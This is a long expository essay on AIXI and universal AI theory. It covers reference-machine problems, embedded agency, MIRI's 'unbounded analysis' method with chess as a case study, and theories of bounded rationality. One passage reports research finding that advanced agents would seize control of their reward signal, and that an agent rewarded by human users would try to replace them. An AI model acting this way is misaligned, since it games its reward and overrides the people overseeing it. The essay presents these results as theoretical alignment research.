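Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy for erasing information, leads to a similar conclusion. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit. Erasing one bit for each candidate would take about 3 × 10<sup>280</sup> joules, while converting all the ordinary matter in the observable universe into energy would release only about 10<sup>70</sup> joules. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid this minimum, but Bremermann's limit would still apply.

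Faster hardware helps only a little, because each extra bit of program length doubles the work. A machine that performs 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, like Frontier, could run every program of up to about 74 bits, or nine characters, for 1,000 steps if it spent a year on each turn. A machine a thousand times faster could handle programs ten bits longer. The search for proofs is even less feasible. The work again roughly doubles with every bit of length, so checking every possible proof of 10,000 bits, about a page of text, would take more than 10<sup>3,000</sup> steps before the agent's first action.

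Hutter called AIXItl only a first step toward a computable universal AI, and thought that removing the factor of 2<sup>l</sup> without giving up universality would probably be very difficult. But he noted that Levin search, an older method that tries out programs in a similar way and has the same factor, had been applied successfully to a variety of problems, so he thought AIXItl might succeed in toy environments. Genewein and colleagues say that researchers have since found more sophisticated approximations of AIXI, but not practical algorithms that scale. They add that brute-force versions need compute to grow very rapidly for intelligence to improve steadily.

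AIXItl supports the claim that enough computing power would make AGI possible, but it needs a computer that could never exist, so it is almost no evidence for the claim about computers that could be built. It also doesn't show that AGI must take that much computation. AIXItl needs so much because it tries every program, and a better method might not have to.

### The choice of reference machine

Even an agent that reached AIXI's level of performance might not perform well, because AIXI's behavior depends on its reference machine, the universal computer whose program lengths determine the starting weights. In prediction, the choice of machine does limited harm because switching machines raises the limit on errors by at most a fixed amount, but Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no such guarantee.

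Leike and Hutter's most striking example is what they call a dogmatic prior. It can be built around any computable strategy, such as always doing nothing. In one possible world, everything behaves exactly as AIXI would ordinarily predict as long as the agent does nothing, but the agent never receives any reward again once it does anything else. Leike and Hutter showed how to construct a reference machine on which this world has a very short program and so a large weight. It might have 99% of the total, leaving 1% for all the ordinary possibilities.

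If the best possible future is worth 1, an agent with these beliefs expects at most about 0.01 from doing something. It will keep doing nothing as long as it expects more than that from inaction. It never learns that it is wrong, because the punishing world and the ordinary ones look identical to an agent that does nothing, so the evidence never changes their relative weights. More compute would let the agent calculate the value of each action more precisely, but it would still make the same choice.

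An agent with a prior like this could do worse than chance at a task as simple as guessing the next bit. Leike and Hutter described a strategy that guesses every third bit right and the others wrong. An AIXI that is dogmatic about that strategy would get only a third of its guesses right, while random guessing would get about half right.

The bad machine can differ only slightly from a good one. With the 99% figure, it can run any of the original machine's programs with a 7-bit prefix added. Seven extra bits of complexity would raise the limit on the total squared error of Solomonoff's predictor by about 2.4, but the same change can turn AIXI from an agent that explores into one that never does anything.

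Leike and Hutter also constructed a prior under which every strategy is optimal for an agent with a fixed lifetime. Each program on the reference machine begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions before the environment receives them. When the agent averages over all possible strings, its actions make no difference to what it expects to happen, so AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

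These results weaken the claim that AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, because the score, like AIXI, depends on a reference machine. AIXI gets the highest score only if it uses the same machine as the test. With a different one, its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable strategy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine.

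An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This criterion doesn't depend on the reference machine, but Leike and Hutter proved that every strategy meets it when the environments include all the computable ones, so it can't distinguish good strategies from bad ones. Suppose a rival does better in some environment than an agent that always does nothing. Then the rival must act in some situation. A program can describe a world that leads both agents into that situation, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that does nothing and no reward to one that acts. The rival does worse in that world, so it doesn't do at least as well everywhere. The same argument applies to any strategy and any rival.

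Leike and Hutter called both of their machines unnatural, and they did not show that an ordinary programming language would cause these problems. But excluding unnatural machines would require a satisfactory definition of a natural one, which nobody has. Requiring short translators to and from a standard machine still leaves open which machine should be the standard. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation he needed has no solution.

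A more constructive reply is to make the agent explore more than AIXI's formula recommends. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks a possible world at random, with probability proportional to that world's current weight, acts for a while as if that world were the real one, and then picks again. Leike proved that such an agent's expected reward eventually approaches the best achievable, without the dependence on the prior that undermines AIXI. Lattimore's BayesExp, which adds bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent, has a similar but weaker guarantee. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* gives a limit-computable version of BayesExp.

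But exploration can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter noted that BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very likely to lose it an extremely large amount of reward. An agent can even satisfy the guarantee by falling into a trap where its actions make no difference, because every action is then equally good. Leike proved a stronger result, which limits how much reward the agent loses while learning, but only for environments in which it can recover from its mistakes. The result does not cover a choice between two unmarked doors, one leading to heaven and the other to hell, because the agent could not recover from choosing the wrong one.

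Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it might still serve as a gold standard. Even with unlimited compute, the designer has to either supply the starting assumptions or accept the risks of exploration.

### Why powerful predictors are complex

Solomonoff's method is simple, but Legg proved in *Machine Super Intelligence* that no computable predictor is both nearly as simple and nearly as powerful. For any computable predictor that guesses the next bit of a sequence, we can write a program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite bit. The predictor gets every bit of that sequence wrong. The program is only a few lines longer than the predictor, so every computable predictor fails on some sequence that is barely more complex than the predictor itself. A predictor that can learn every computable sequence of up to a billion bits of complexity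 must therefore contain about a billion bits itself. This limit does not apply to Solomonoff's method because the method is not computable.

Legg also showed that no fixed system of axioms can prove that such a predictor works beyond a certain level of complexity. If one could do so for arbitrarily high levels, a short program could search through the proofs until it found one for a very high level, then run the predictor it described. That short program would itself be a powerful predictor, which the first result rules out.

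This seems to suggest that no amount of compute can make up for a lack of built-in complexity. But the sequence that defeats a predictor takes longer to generate than the predictor takes to make its guesses, because generating it requires running the predictor. If the designer knows that the environment generates each bit within a certain time, and the predictor has much more time than that, a short program is enough. It can try every program that works within the time limit, in order of length, and use the first one that fits the data. It will make only a finite number of mistakes before it finds one that keeps working. Compute can therefore replace complexity in the predictor, provided the predictor has much more compute than the world it is predicting. An ordinary computer is part of the world, so it cannot have more compute than the whole world does. It may also have to deal with other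 computers as powerful as itself.

### An agent outside its world

AIXI is defined as separate from its environment, so nothing that happens there can alter how it makes decisions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) mentions a common comparison with someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is running their mind. A real AGI would run on hardware that people could unplug, damage or reprogram, and it would presumably need to know that.

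AIXI has a flaw that learning can't fix. It considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, so it never considers an environment that contains itself or another AIXI. If two AIXIs played a game against each other, neither would have the correct explanation among its hypotheses. Theorists call this the grain of truth problem, because a Bayesian learner's usual guarantees apply only if it initially gives the true explanation some probability.

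The most direct repair is to treat the agent's own actions as part of the data, so that a single set of programs has to account for both what the agent sees and what it does. Wyeth and Hutter tested this idea on a very simple environment that returns the agent's last action as a reward of 0 or 1. They showed that for some sequences of actions, the probability the predictor assigns to the next reward matching the action never settles near 1. But an adversary would have to choose those actions, and the agent might never choose them itself, so nobody knows whether it would behave badly in practice. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to one solves the problem for environments that involve no chance, but whether it also works for environments with chance is an open question.

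Researchers at MIRI took a different approach with reflective oracles. An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could. A reflective oracle answers whether a given program's probability of outputting 1 is above some threshold, even if that program consults the same oracle. A program could therefore query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random, with equal chances of yes and no. The program then outputs 1 half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

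An AIXI with access to a reflective oracle can consider worlds that contain agents with the same access, including itself. Leike used such an oracle to construct a set of possible worlds that includes the agents' opponents, and proved that agents using Thompson sampling over this set learn to play almost as well as possible against one another in any computable game. This oracle is limit-computable, so a program can approach it through better and better guesses. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated answer to the problem. They think its main limitation is that it still models an agent with unbounded compute, which leaves it unclear how the agent would treat improvements to its own program.

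*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to an agent that weighs programs for whole universes, each of which generates both the agent's actions and everything else. The agent is therefore uncertain about its own behavior and learns about itself by observing what it does. This changes how it treats agents similar to itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An ordinary AIXI treats its choice as independent of the other player's. The new agent, when playing against an exact copy of itself, can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

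To make this work, Meulemans and colleagues needed a predictor whose list of possible universes includes ones that contain the same predictor. They proved that such a predictor exists and gave two ways to construct it. One uses reflective oracles, which allow agents to have different priors and to plan without a time limit, but these oracles arbitrarily distribute the probability belonging to programs that never finish. The other uses a new oracle that answers questions about the predictor's own forecasts. It avoids this arbitrariness, but all the agents must share one prior and can plan only a fixed number of turns ahead.

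Genewein and colleagues cite this work as having addressed the agent's inability to see itself as part of its world and to consider other AIXIs. It has done so within the theory, under strong assumptions. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are still incomputable and must consider incomputable universes. All the agents must also consult the same oracle, whose answers are in effect made consistent in advance. Two AI systems built by different companies would have nothing like it. It is also still unclear how an agent could safely change its own program or goals.

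The new framework may even make dogmatic beliefs worse. AIXI with a bad prior might believe that the world will punish it for trying something new. An agent in the new framework, which also learns about the world from its own actions, can believe that trying something new is itself evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues proved that such beliefs can lock the agent into any fixed strategy.

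People have no oracle and no complete model of themselves, yet they predict their own behavior and one another's well enough to live together. This suggests that AGI defined by human ability could manage with a rough model of itself, and that only the theorems require a perfect one. But the theorems don't guarantee that an agent with a rough model will learn. Meulemans and colleagues think any practical version, such as a neural network, will probably violate the assumption that the truth is among the possibilities the agent considers. They don't know whether its performance would then decline gradually or collapse.

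## The case for setting hardware limits aside first

The advice to design AGI as if compute were abundant doesn't depend on anyone building AIXI or even coming close. Researchers at MIRI developed the method, which they call unbounded analysis. It means working out how to solve a problem with unlimited compute before asking how to solve it with limited compute. In their terms, a program that needs an impossibly large computer is an unbounded solution, and one that a real computer can run is a bounded solution. AIXI is the leading unbounded solution for an agent that seeks reward, but nobody has found a bounded one that does the same job. People have found both kinds of solution for chess, and advocates of the method rely heavily on that history.

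### Chess from Poe to Deep Blue

In 1769 a Hungarian nobleman, Baron Kempelen, built a figure in Turkish dress that sat at a large wooden box and appeared to play chess. Edgar Allan Poe saw it several times, and in April 1836 he published an essay in the Southern Literary Messenger arguing that a person was hiding in the box. He was right, but he also argued that no mechanism could play chess, and thought mathematics could prove it.

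Poe knew of the calculating machine Charles Babbage had designed. He reasoned that it is easy to imagine gears carrying out a calculation, because each step follows inevitably from the one before. He thought chess was different because no move follows inevitably from the last, and even if the machine's own moves were fixed in advance, the opponent's free choices would upset them.

The mathematician Claude Shannon supplied the missing idea 114 years later. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) showed that a machine could in principle play perfectly by searching every possible game. Such a machine doesn't need to predict its opponent, because it has prepared for every reply. Its own rule for choosing the best move determines what it plays when the rules of chess allow several moves, so gears could carry out the steps after all.

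Shannon also calculated how long an exhaustive search would take. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves each gives about 10<sup>120</sup>. At one line of play per microsecond, he wrote, the machine would need over 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. His figures in fact come to about 10<sup>106</sup> years. The lecturer Hsu (2025) estimated in *Shannon’s 1950 chess paper* that computers are now about 10<sup>8</sup> times faster, which still leaves 10<sup>98</sup> years. Shannon also suggested a dictionary that gives the right move for every position, but it would need about 10<sup>43</sup> entries.

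Shannon spent only a few sentences on the perfect player. Most of his paper is about what he saw as the real problem, playing about as well as a good human. He proposed a formula that scores a position by the pieces on the board, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, plus small adjustments for weak pawns and freedom of movement. The machine would look a few moves ahead, score the positions it reached, and work backwards as if the game ended there. In his example, White has three possible moves, and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies would leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. Shannon saw that the score would be misleading in the middle of an exchange, when one side is briefly a queen ahead, so he wanted the machine to keep looking until the position was quiet.

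IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) reports that it examined 200 million positions a second, while Kasparov examined two. At only 200 times the speed of the machine in Shannon's calculation, Deep Blue was still far too slow to search every game, and programmers had instead found ways to search less.

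A central technique was alpha-beta pruning. In Shannon's illustration, the machine first finds that one move guarantees it a score of +1. It then considers a second move and finds that Black has a reply that would leave the machine at −7. It can ignore Black's other replies to that move, because the move is already worse than the first. The machine still chooses the same move as it would after a full search to the same depth. In the best case, pruning lets a program look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation. At Deep Blue's speed, three minutes of search without pruning would cover about seven turns, counting each player's move as one turn, while perfectly pruned search would cover about fourteen.

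Programmers added other techniques, most of which Schaeffer lists:

| Technique | How it helps |
|---|---|
| Move reordering | Tries the most promising moves first, so that pruning removes more of the rest |
| Transposition tables | Store the result for a position and reuse it when a different order of moves leads there |
| Iterative deepening | Searches one turn ahead, then two, then three, so that a move is always ready and each round guides the next |
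| Extensions and reductions | Look further along critical lines of play and less far along others |
| Parallel search | Divides the work among many processors |

All these techniques work on the tree of moves and replies, the idea Poe lacked. Someone who had never thought of the tree could hardly have invented a way to prune it. This is good evidence that an unbounded solution can provide concepts that practical programs need, even if nobody ever runs the solution.

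But the practical program also needed the idea of being somewhat ahead, which a perfect player has no use for. With perfect search, every position is won, drawn or lost. Shannon imagined two players of unlimited intellect who survey the pieces for a moment, then end the game with a resignation or an agreed draw. For them, the smallest winning advantage is as good as checkmate next move. A player who can't see to the end of the game has to estimate who is ahead and by how much, and Shannon took his scores for this from the working rules of human players.

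The unbounded version can also mislead people about what is difficult. Poe noticed that the Turk sometimes lost, and argued in the Southern Literary Messenger that a genuine machine never would, since making one that wins every game is no harder in principle than making one that wins a single game. Shannon called this a non sequitur, and he was right about machines with limited compute. With unlimited compute, Poe was nearly right. A perfect player can't force a win from a drawn position, but it is a simpler program than a merely good player.

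### The argument in steps

MIRI chose its research problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler. The reasoning behind this, applied to compute, goes roughly as follows:

1. Any program that solves a problem on a real computer would also solve it on an unlimited one.
2. So if nobody can write a program that would solve the problem on an unlimited computer, nobody can write one for a real computer either.
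3. In that case the obstacle is a missing idea, because better hardware would not help.
4. Missing ideas are easier to find in a simple setting, where researchers don't have to worry about speed at the same time.
5. Once someone has found the idea, it will help with practical designs.
6. Researchers should therefore look for an unbounded solution first and reduce its cost afterwards.

The second step is valid because a program that works on a small computer also works on a bigger one, so any practical solution would also work with unlimited computing power.

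The inference assumes that only the solver gets the extra compute. Banks protect messages with codes that an eavesdropper could break given enough time, so giving everyone unlimited compute would make the bank's problem harder. An AGI facing equally powerful rivals might be in a similar position. Advocates of unbounded analysis recognize this, and they claim an unbounded solution for reward-seeking agents only when the agent's environment does not have unlimited compute.

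The converse of the third step doesn't hold, so finding a solution that assumes unlimited computing power wouldn't show that only the hardware is missing. Shannon described such a solution for chess in 1950, but building a practical champion-level program still took many more ideas.

### Does the unbounded solution have to come first?

The fourth and fifth steps are claims about how research tends to go, and the advice in the sixth depends on them. Researchers don't logically have to solve the unbounded problem first, because a practical program would also solve it. For example, in 1914 Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king. As Shannon explained, the machine could follow explicit rules for that ending, so Torres y Quevedo didn't need a general method for perfect chess.

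Trained neural networks are a much bigger exception. A network can learn to do things, such as hold a conversation, that nobody knew how to write out as rules, and nobody can fully explain how it does them. This is consistent with the second step, since the developers could run the same programs on an unlimited computer. But they did not start by working out an ideal solution, and they don't understand the networks the way Shannon understood the perfect chess player.

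In a 2015 essay, MIRI acknowledged that deep networks worked well without a theory to explain why, and compared the situation to building AI without probability theory. It argued that researchers could probably get quite far that way but would lack basic tools. For instance, they couldn't check whether a system gave some possibility a probability of zero and so could never learn that it was true. MIRI argued that understanding makes reliable design more likely, but did not claim that progress was impossible without it.

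The essay divided open problems in AI into those that people could already solve in principle and those that nobody could solve even by brute force. It put answering questions about pictures and conversations in the first group, but stressed that practical solutions were a long way off. Trained networks have since made enormous progress on both tasks. That fits MIRI's division, but it doesn't show that the solution in principle helped anyone find the practical one. MIRI mentioned that the founders of DeepMind regarded the completion of Legg's thesis as one of four signs that the time was right to start working on AGI. This is some evidence that the theory influenced when people began, but little evidence that it influenced how they later trained networks.

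The diamond goal belongs to the second group, because brute-force methods can compute what each candidate explanation predicts the agent will see but can't identify carbon atoms within it. Language models have evidently learned a lot about carbon atoms without anyone deciding how to represent them, so training may get around part of the problem. It is less clear that a system trained this way would reliably keep pursuing diamonds as its understanding of physics changed, which was the harder part of MIRI's question.

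MIRI also pointed to successful precedents. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out a theory of computation before anyone had built a modern computer. For centuries, people who tried to formalize uncertainty kept running into paradoxes, until Andrey Kolmogorov and others gave probability theory a firm basis that engineers now rely on. These cases show that the approach can work, but not how often, because MIRI listed only successes. Other technologies developed in the opposite order. Engineers had been building steam engines for more than a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics.

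### How the method can go wrong

Advocates of unbounded analysis have themselves described its main pitfalls. One is to simplify away the part of the problem that made it worth studying. Suppose, for example, that an agent can write its own replacement and wants to be sure that the successor will pursue the same goals. With unlimited compute, the obvious solution is to simulate the successor exactly, work out everything it would do and the consequences, and approve it if the outcome is good.

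But an agent can only simulate something smaller than itself. If it has 1,000 units of memory and needs one for its own bookkeeping, its successor can have at most 999, the next can have 998, and so on. An agent that checks its successors by exact simulation could never approve one more capable than itself, which self-improvement requires. Exact simulation also avoids the more interesting question of how to trust a successor whose thoughts the agent can't follow in detail, which people face whenever they trust someone cleverer than they are.

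The recommended response is to state exactly what was wrong and add a requirement that rules it out. Here, the agent must approve its successor by reasoning about it in general terms, without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists this topic in MIRI's research agenda as Vingean reflection, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

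A second attempt gives the agent unlimited time to search for a mathematical proof that its successor will behave well. This is still wildly impractical, but it no longer makes the problem trivial, because nobody knew how to build such an agent even with unlimited search. Part of the difficulty is that, as Kurt Gödel proved, a consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The agent therefore can't use its axioms to prove that a successor with the same axioms will never prove something false. Advocates concede that this difficulty might be a product of the logical setup and might not affect agents that reason with probabilities. If so, the exercise would have revealed a problem that no real system would face.

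Another pitfall is to hide the difficulty in an undefined term. Someone could say that the ideal chess program plays the move with the greatest "goodness", give goodness a Greek letter, and write pages of formulas without explaining how to calculate it. Similarly, AIXI has no way to represent damage to its own hardware, so a designer might add a term for the value of everything the agent does to itself. Unless the designer can say how to compute that term, there is still no program, even for an unlimited computer. Advocates treat a suspiciously easy paper as a warning sign of both pitfalls.

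The most serious pitfall is that nobody can run the code, and programmers usually discover their misunderstandings when a program fails. Advocates reply that an experienced programmer at a whiteboard can often notice vagueness when some part of the program proves impossible to write. That is a reasonable safeguard against undefined terms, but it does much less to catch precise claims that are false. Other theorists can catch those, though it may take them a long time. In 2000, for example, Hutter made a slightly optimistic claim about approaching AIXI, which Leike corrected in 2016.

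A proof also covers only what its author thought to include. MIRI's essay described a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a search program to design an oscillating circuit. One design did not use the capacitors and instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver, which picked up a signal from a nearby computer. MIRI argued that testing in a simulation without radio waves would not have revealed this, so tests are not enough and designers need to understand how the search works. But a mathematical model without radio waves would not have revealed it either.

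### Do infinite resources simplify the problem or replace it?

In online discussions of the method, one critic objected that the gap between infinity and any finite number is infinite, so an infinite system isn't a simple version of a finite one. The critic argued that AIXI shows much of intelligence is easy with infinite resources, but that this hasn't helped anyone build real AI, and that the best real systems are not cut-down versions of AIXI. The computer scientist Pei Wang goes further and includes coping with limited resources in his definition of intelligence.

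A defender answered that people have to crawl before they can walk, and that it would be extraordinary if studying AIXI taught researchers nothing. The critic replied that studying AIXI could teach researchers something and still be a poor use of their time, since other work might teach them more.

Chess gives each side some support. The tree of moves carried over from the unlimited machine to the real one, so ideas can transfer between machines that differ in kind. But the idea of being somewhat ahead had to come from elsewhere, and nothing about the perfect player suggested that anyone would need it. For AGI, the comparable additions might be most of the work. Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods able to use more compute tend to win in the long run. That is a reason to design for more compute than one has today, but not for an unlimited amount.

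A reader of MIRI's essay made a related complaint about an "obsession with exact solutions". The reply was that even AIXI never learns exactly what its environment is, and that an agent inside the world it models has no hope of an exact solution. That answers the complaint about exactness, but it also means that in the problem MIRI cared about most, the agent is smaller than its world, so the analysis has to keep some limits.

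The better answer to the charge that AIXI has been useless is that it helped people foresee problems. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) defends this use of theory. Exploratory engineering is Eric Drexler's term for studying what known physical law allows before anyone has the tools to build it. In 1959 Richard Feynman argued that the laws of physics would allow people to write the whole Encyclopaedia Britannica on the head of a pin, and in 2007 Israeli scientists fitted the Hebrew Bible into an even smaller area. Scientists likewise studied spaceflight before the first satellite, and have devised algorithms for quantum computers that nobody can yet build.

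These precedents only partly support unbounded analysis, because they all concern machines that physics permits. Muehlhauser and Hibbard accepted this restriction, so they excluded AIXI itself, which is uncomputable. They relied on finite variants and said the results they described did not need infinite computation. They also acknowledged that such models might never lead to useful designs. One approximation of AIXI could play Pac-Man and other simple games, but some experts doubted that this was a promising route to human-level AI.

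Researchers who set hardware limits aside valued being able to prove things about whole classes of agents. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of advanced agent would take direct control of the signal that delivers their reward, like the rats in 1950s experiments that kept pressing a lever wired to their brains and stopped eating. Daniel Dewey showed that an agent rewarded by human users would try to replace them with something that gave rewards more reliably. Researchers could see these problems and start looking for remedies without building the agents. Bill Hibbard found that an agent could avoid the problem Ring and Orseau described if, among other conditions, its goals referred to its model of the world instead of to a reward signal. How far such results apply to a trained network depends on how closely it behaves like an agent that maximizes reward.

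### Why alignment researchers wanted the theory first

MIRI developed unbounded analysis for alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It wanted unusually high confidence in a very capable system before anyone switched it on, because a failure might leave no chance to try again. This goal strengthens the case for understanding the solution first. A company can sell a network that works for unknown reasons, but it is hard to be confident that it will keep working in untested situations. So the success of trained networks counts more against unbounded analysis as a route to AGI than as a route to safe AGI.

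The method has not yet produced that confidence. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Nate Soares, who wrote the 2015 essay, and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment with its current cognitive ability and should try to enhance human intelligence instead. They did not recommend a different technical approach, so their view may reflect how hard they think alignment is more than any flaw in the method.

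## Theories that build limited resources into intelligence

Several researchers think intelligence is largely the skill of managing with too little time, memory and information. In their view, anyone who assumes unlimited compute and leaves limits on time and memory for later, as unbounded analysis does, has removed the thing they set out to study. A human chess player constantly has to decide which moves deserve attention and when to stop thinking, decisions that a perfect player with unlimited compute never faces.

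### Wang's requirement

Pei Wang of Temple University has defended this view since the 1990s. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defined intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". In *Intelligence under restriction*, part of an online book, he explained that an intelligent system must have three properties:

- **Finite.** Its hardware holds a limited amount of data and processes it at a limited speed, and the system itself has to cope when it runs short.
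- **Open.** It accepts whatever information and tasks arrive, including facts that conflict with its beliefs and problems beyond its current ability.
- **Real-time.** New tasks can turn up at any moment, with deadlines that the system did not choose.

"Insufficient" is a stronger condition than "limited". Every computer has limited resources, but most programs have enough for the tasks they accept and don't attempt the rest. If a program takes three seconds to solve a problem, a user who stops it after two gets no answer, and waiting longer than three adds nothing. When a disk is full, the user decides what to delete. Wang calls such systems instinctive rather than intelligent.

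His requirement excludes programs that sort lists or do arithmetic, the exhaustive chess program, and AIXI, which assumes unlimited resources. AIXItl is finite but would presumably fail too, because its environment has to wait on every turn while AIXItl finishes a fixed amount of work.

Researchers have found ways to handle particular shortages. Some programs forget old data to save memory. "Anytime" algorithms improve their answer the longer they run, so a user can stop them at any point. Wang thinks that each of these methods deals with one shortage while assuming that the system has enough of everything else. He regards the shortages as parts of a single problem that researchers should study together. His view is a direct objection to unbounded analysis, which depends on studying the algorithm first and the lack of compute afterwards.

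Under this definition, solving a problem no longer takes intelligence once programmers know how to solve it with the hardware they have. AI researchers often complain that people stop calling a problem "AI" as soon as a computer can solve it, but Wang considers this fair. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, Crosby and Shevlin suggested giving slightly more weight to success at tasks, which they thought would bring the definition closer to how people talk about animals and human experts.

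### Finite agents and finite worlds

In November 2002, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel argued on a mailing list that the general problem of intelligence requires infinite resources. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, and reasoned that any finite system can solve only a vanishingly small fraction of the problems one could state. Another contributor replied that a well-designed system could adapt to the problems it met regularly, as people do. Goertzel agreed, but said that adapting could not remove the basic limit.

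Goertzel accepted the theorems about unlimited compute and drew a conclusion much like Hutter's from them. He argued that if intelligence means maximizing some measure of how a system behaves, AIXI and AIXItl show that building AGI is basically a problem of using time and memory efficiently. In the posts collected in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, he called the work on AIXI more exciting in theory than in practice because AIXItl requires an enormous amount of computation.

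In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) found Wang's argument convincing and tried to rebuild the Legg–Hutter measure without infinities. He cited physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe contains at most 10<sup>90</sup> bits of information. That would make the universe a finite-state machine, a system with a fixed number of possible states whose next state depends only on its current state and its input. Hibbard's test environments are also finite-state machines, and he set a lower and an upper limit on how many states they can have.

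The lower limit stops a few trivial environments from dominating the score. Hibbard had shown that this can happen in the original measure, where the choice of reference machine can make any single environment count for half of the possible total. The upper limit makes the number of environments finite, so weights don't have to shrink toward zero as environments get more complex. Hibbard saw this as an advantage because the environments serve as test questions, and harder questions should count for more.

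However, making everything finite did not guarantee that agents would get different scores. Hibbard proved that every agent gets exactly the same score if all environments of a given size count equally and none ever returns to an earlier state. For each environment that gives a point at some step, another behaves identically until then and gives no point, so the past gives no information about future points. Hibbard believed that our universe never returns to an earlier state, because of the second law of thermodynamics.

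Hibbard's solution was to write the environments as short programs in an ordinary programming language that works with numbers, so that similar situations tend to have similar results. A designer who wants a useful measure must still make assumptions about what the world is like. Hibbard limited only the environments, so an agent with unlimited compute could still take his test, and the test would not lower its score for the resources it used.

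### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell, who said that a faster machine only gives the wrong answer faster, had put the limits on the agent in the mid-1990s. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argued that AI research had been aiming at a standard no program could meet. They compared four possible standards:

| Standard | What the agent must do | Difficulty |
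|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Take the best action at every moment | Choosing takes time, so no real program can do it except in trivial cases |
| Calculative rationality | Eventually find what would have been the best action when it started thinking | In chess, the answer might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long |
| Metalevel rationality | Choose the best combination of calculations and action | Deciding what to calculate also takes time, and may be harder than the original problem |
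| Bounded optimality | Run the best program that its machine can run | Somebody has to find the program |

They defined a bounded-optimal program as:

l<sub>opt</sub> = arg max<sub>l ∈ L<sub>M</sub></sub> V(l, M, E)

M is the machine, L<sub>M</sub> is the set of programs it can run, and E is the set of environments the agent might face, each with a probability. V is the average score program l achieves on M, including anything it loses by being slow. The formula selects the program with the highest score. A perfectly rational agent maximizes the same kind of score, but over every possible way of behaving, including those that no program could produce in time.

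Russell and Subramanian distinguished computable behavior from feasible behavior. A behavior is computable if some program eventually gives the right output, and feasible on a particular machine if some program running on that machine gives it on time. An exhaustive search on a personal computer would eventually find the right chess move, but the game clock would run out long before the search finished.

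A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 67 million bits, so it could store roughly 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. At least one of them must get the best results in chess tournaments. A bounded optimal program therefore always exists, though people may not know how to find it. The definition limits only the compute the program uses when it runs, so a designer with an unlimited computer could test every program and install the best one on the small machine, provided the test was a good guide to real tournaments.

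A small example, with numbers from Russell and Subramanian, shows why the best program for a slow machine may not be a cut-down version of the ideal. Suppose a mail sorter has ten seconds to read a handwritten zip code before the next letter arrives, and its designer has three procedures to choose from:

| Procedure | Chance of a correct answer | Time on a fast machine | Time at half the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
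| A | 20% | 2 seconds | 4 seconds |
| B | 50% | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| C | 70% | 7 seconds | 14 seconds |

C is the best choice with unlimited time and also on the fast machine, where it finishes with three seconds to spare. On the slow machine, C would still be running when the next letter arrived, and stopping it early would produce no answer. The best program there is B, which may work in a completely different way. Russell and Subramanian proved that, for agents built from procedures like these, the best program for a known deadline is the most accurate procedure that can finish in time.

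If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within the ten seconds, B is the better choice even on the fast machine. B finishes in time for half of the letters and gets 25% of all letters right, while C finishes in time for only 30% and gets 21% of all letters right.

In a simulation of a mail sorter, Russell and Subramanian compared single neural networks with sequences of networks, in which a fast network gives a rough answer and slower ones then try to improve it. The best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network at the most productive sorting speed, without extra computing power. Its advantage grew when the letters arrived less regularly. Russell and Subramanian assumed how the networks' accuracy would rise with running time, so the result illustrates the theory but is not evidence about real sorting machines.

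They believed that designs that are right only with unlimited time may be poor starting points for practical ones, but admitted this was unproven. They also thought John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was probably correct that the young field needed to study what programs could do in principle before asking what they could do in practice. The mail example shows that cutting down the ideal program can fail, but not how often. This approach worked fairly well in chess, where programs that use iterative deepening run shortened versions of the full search.

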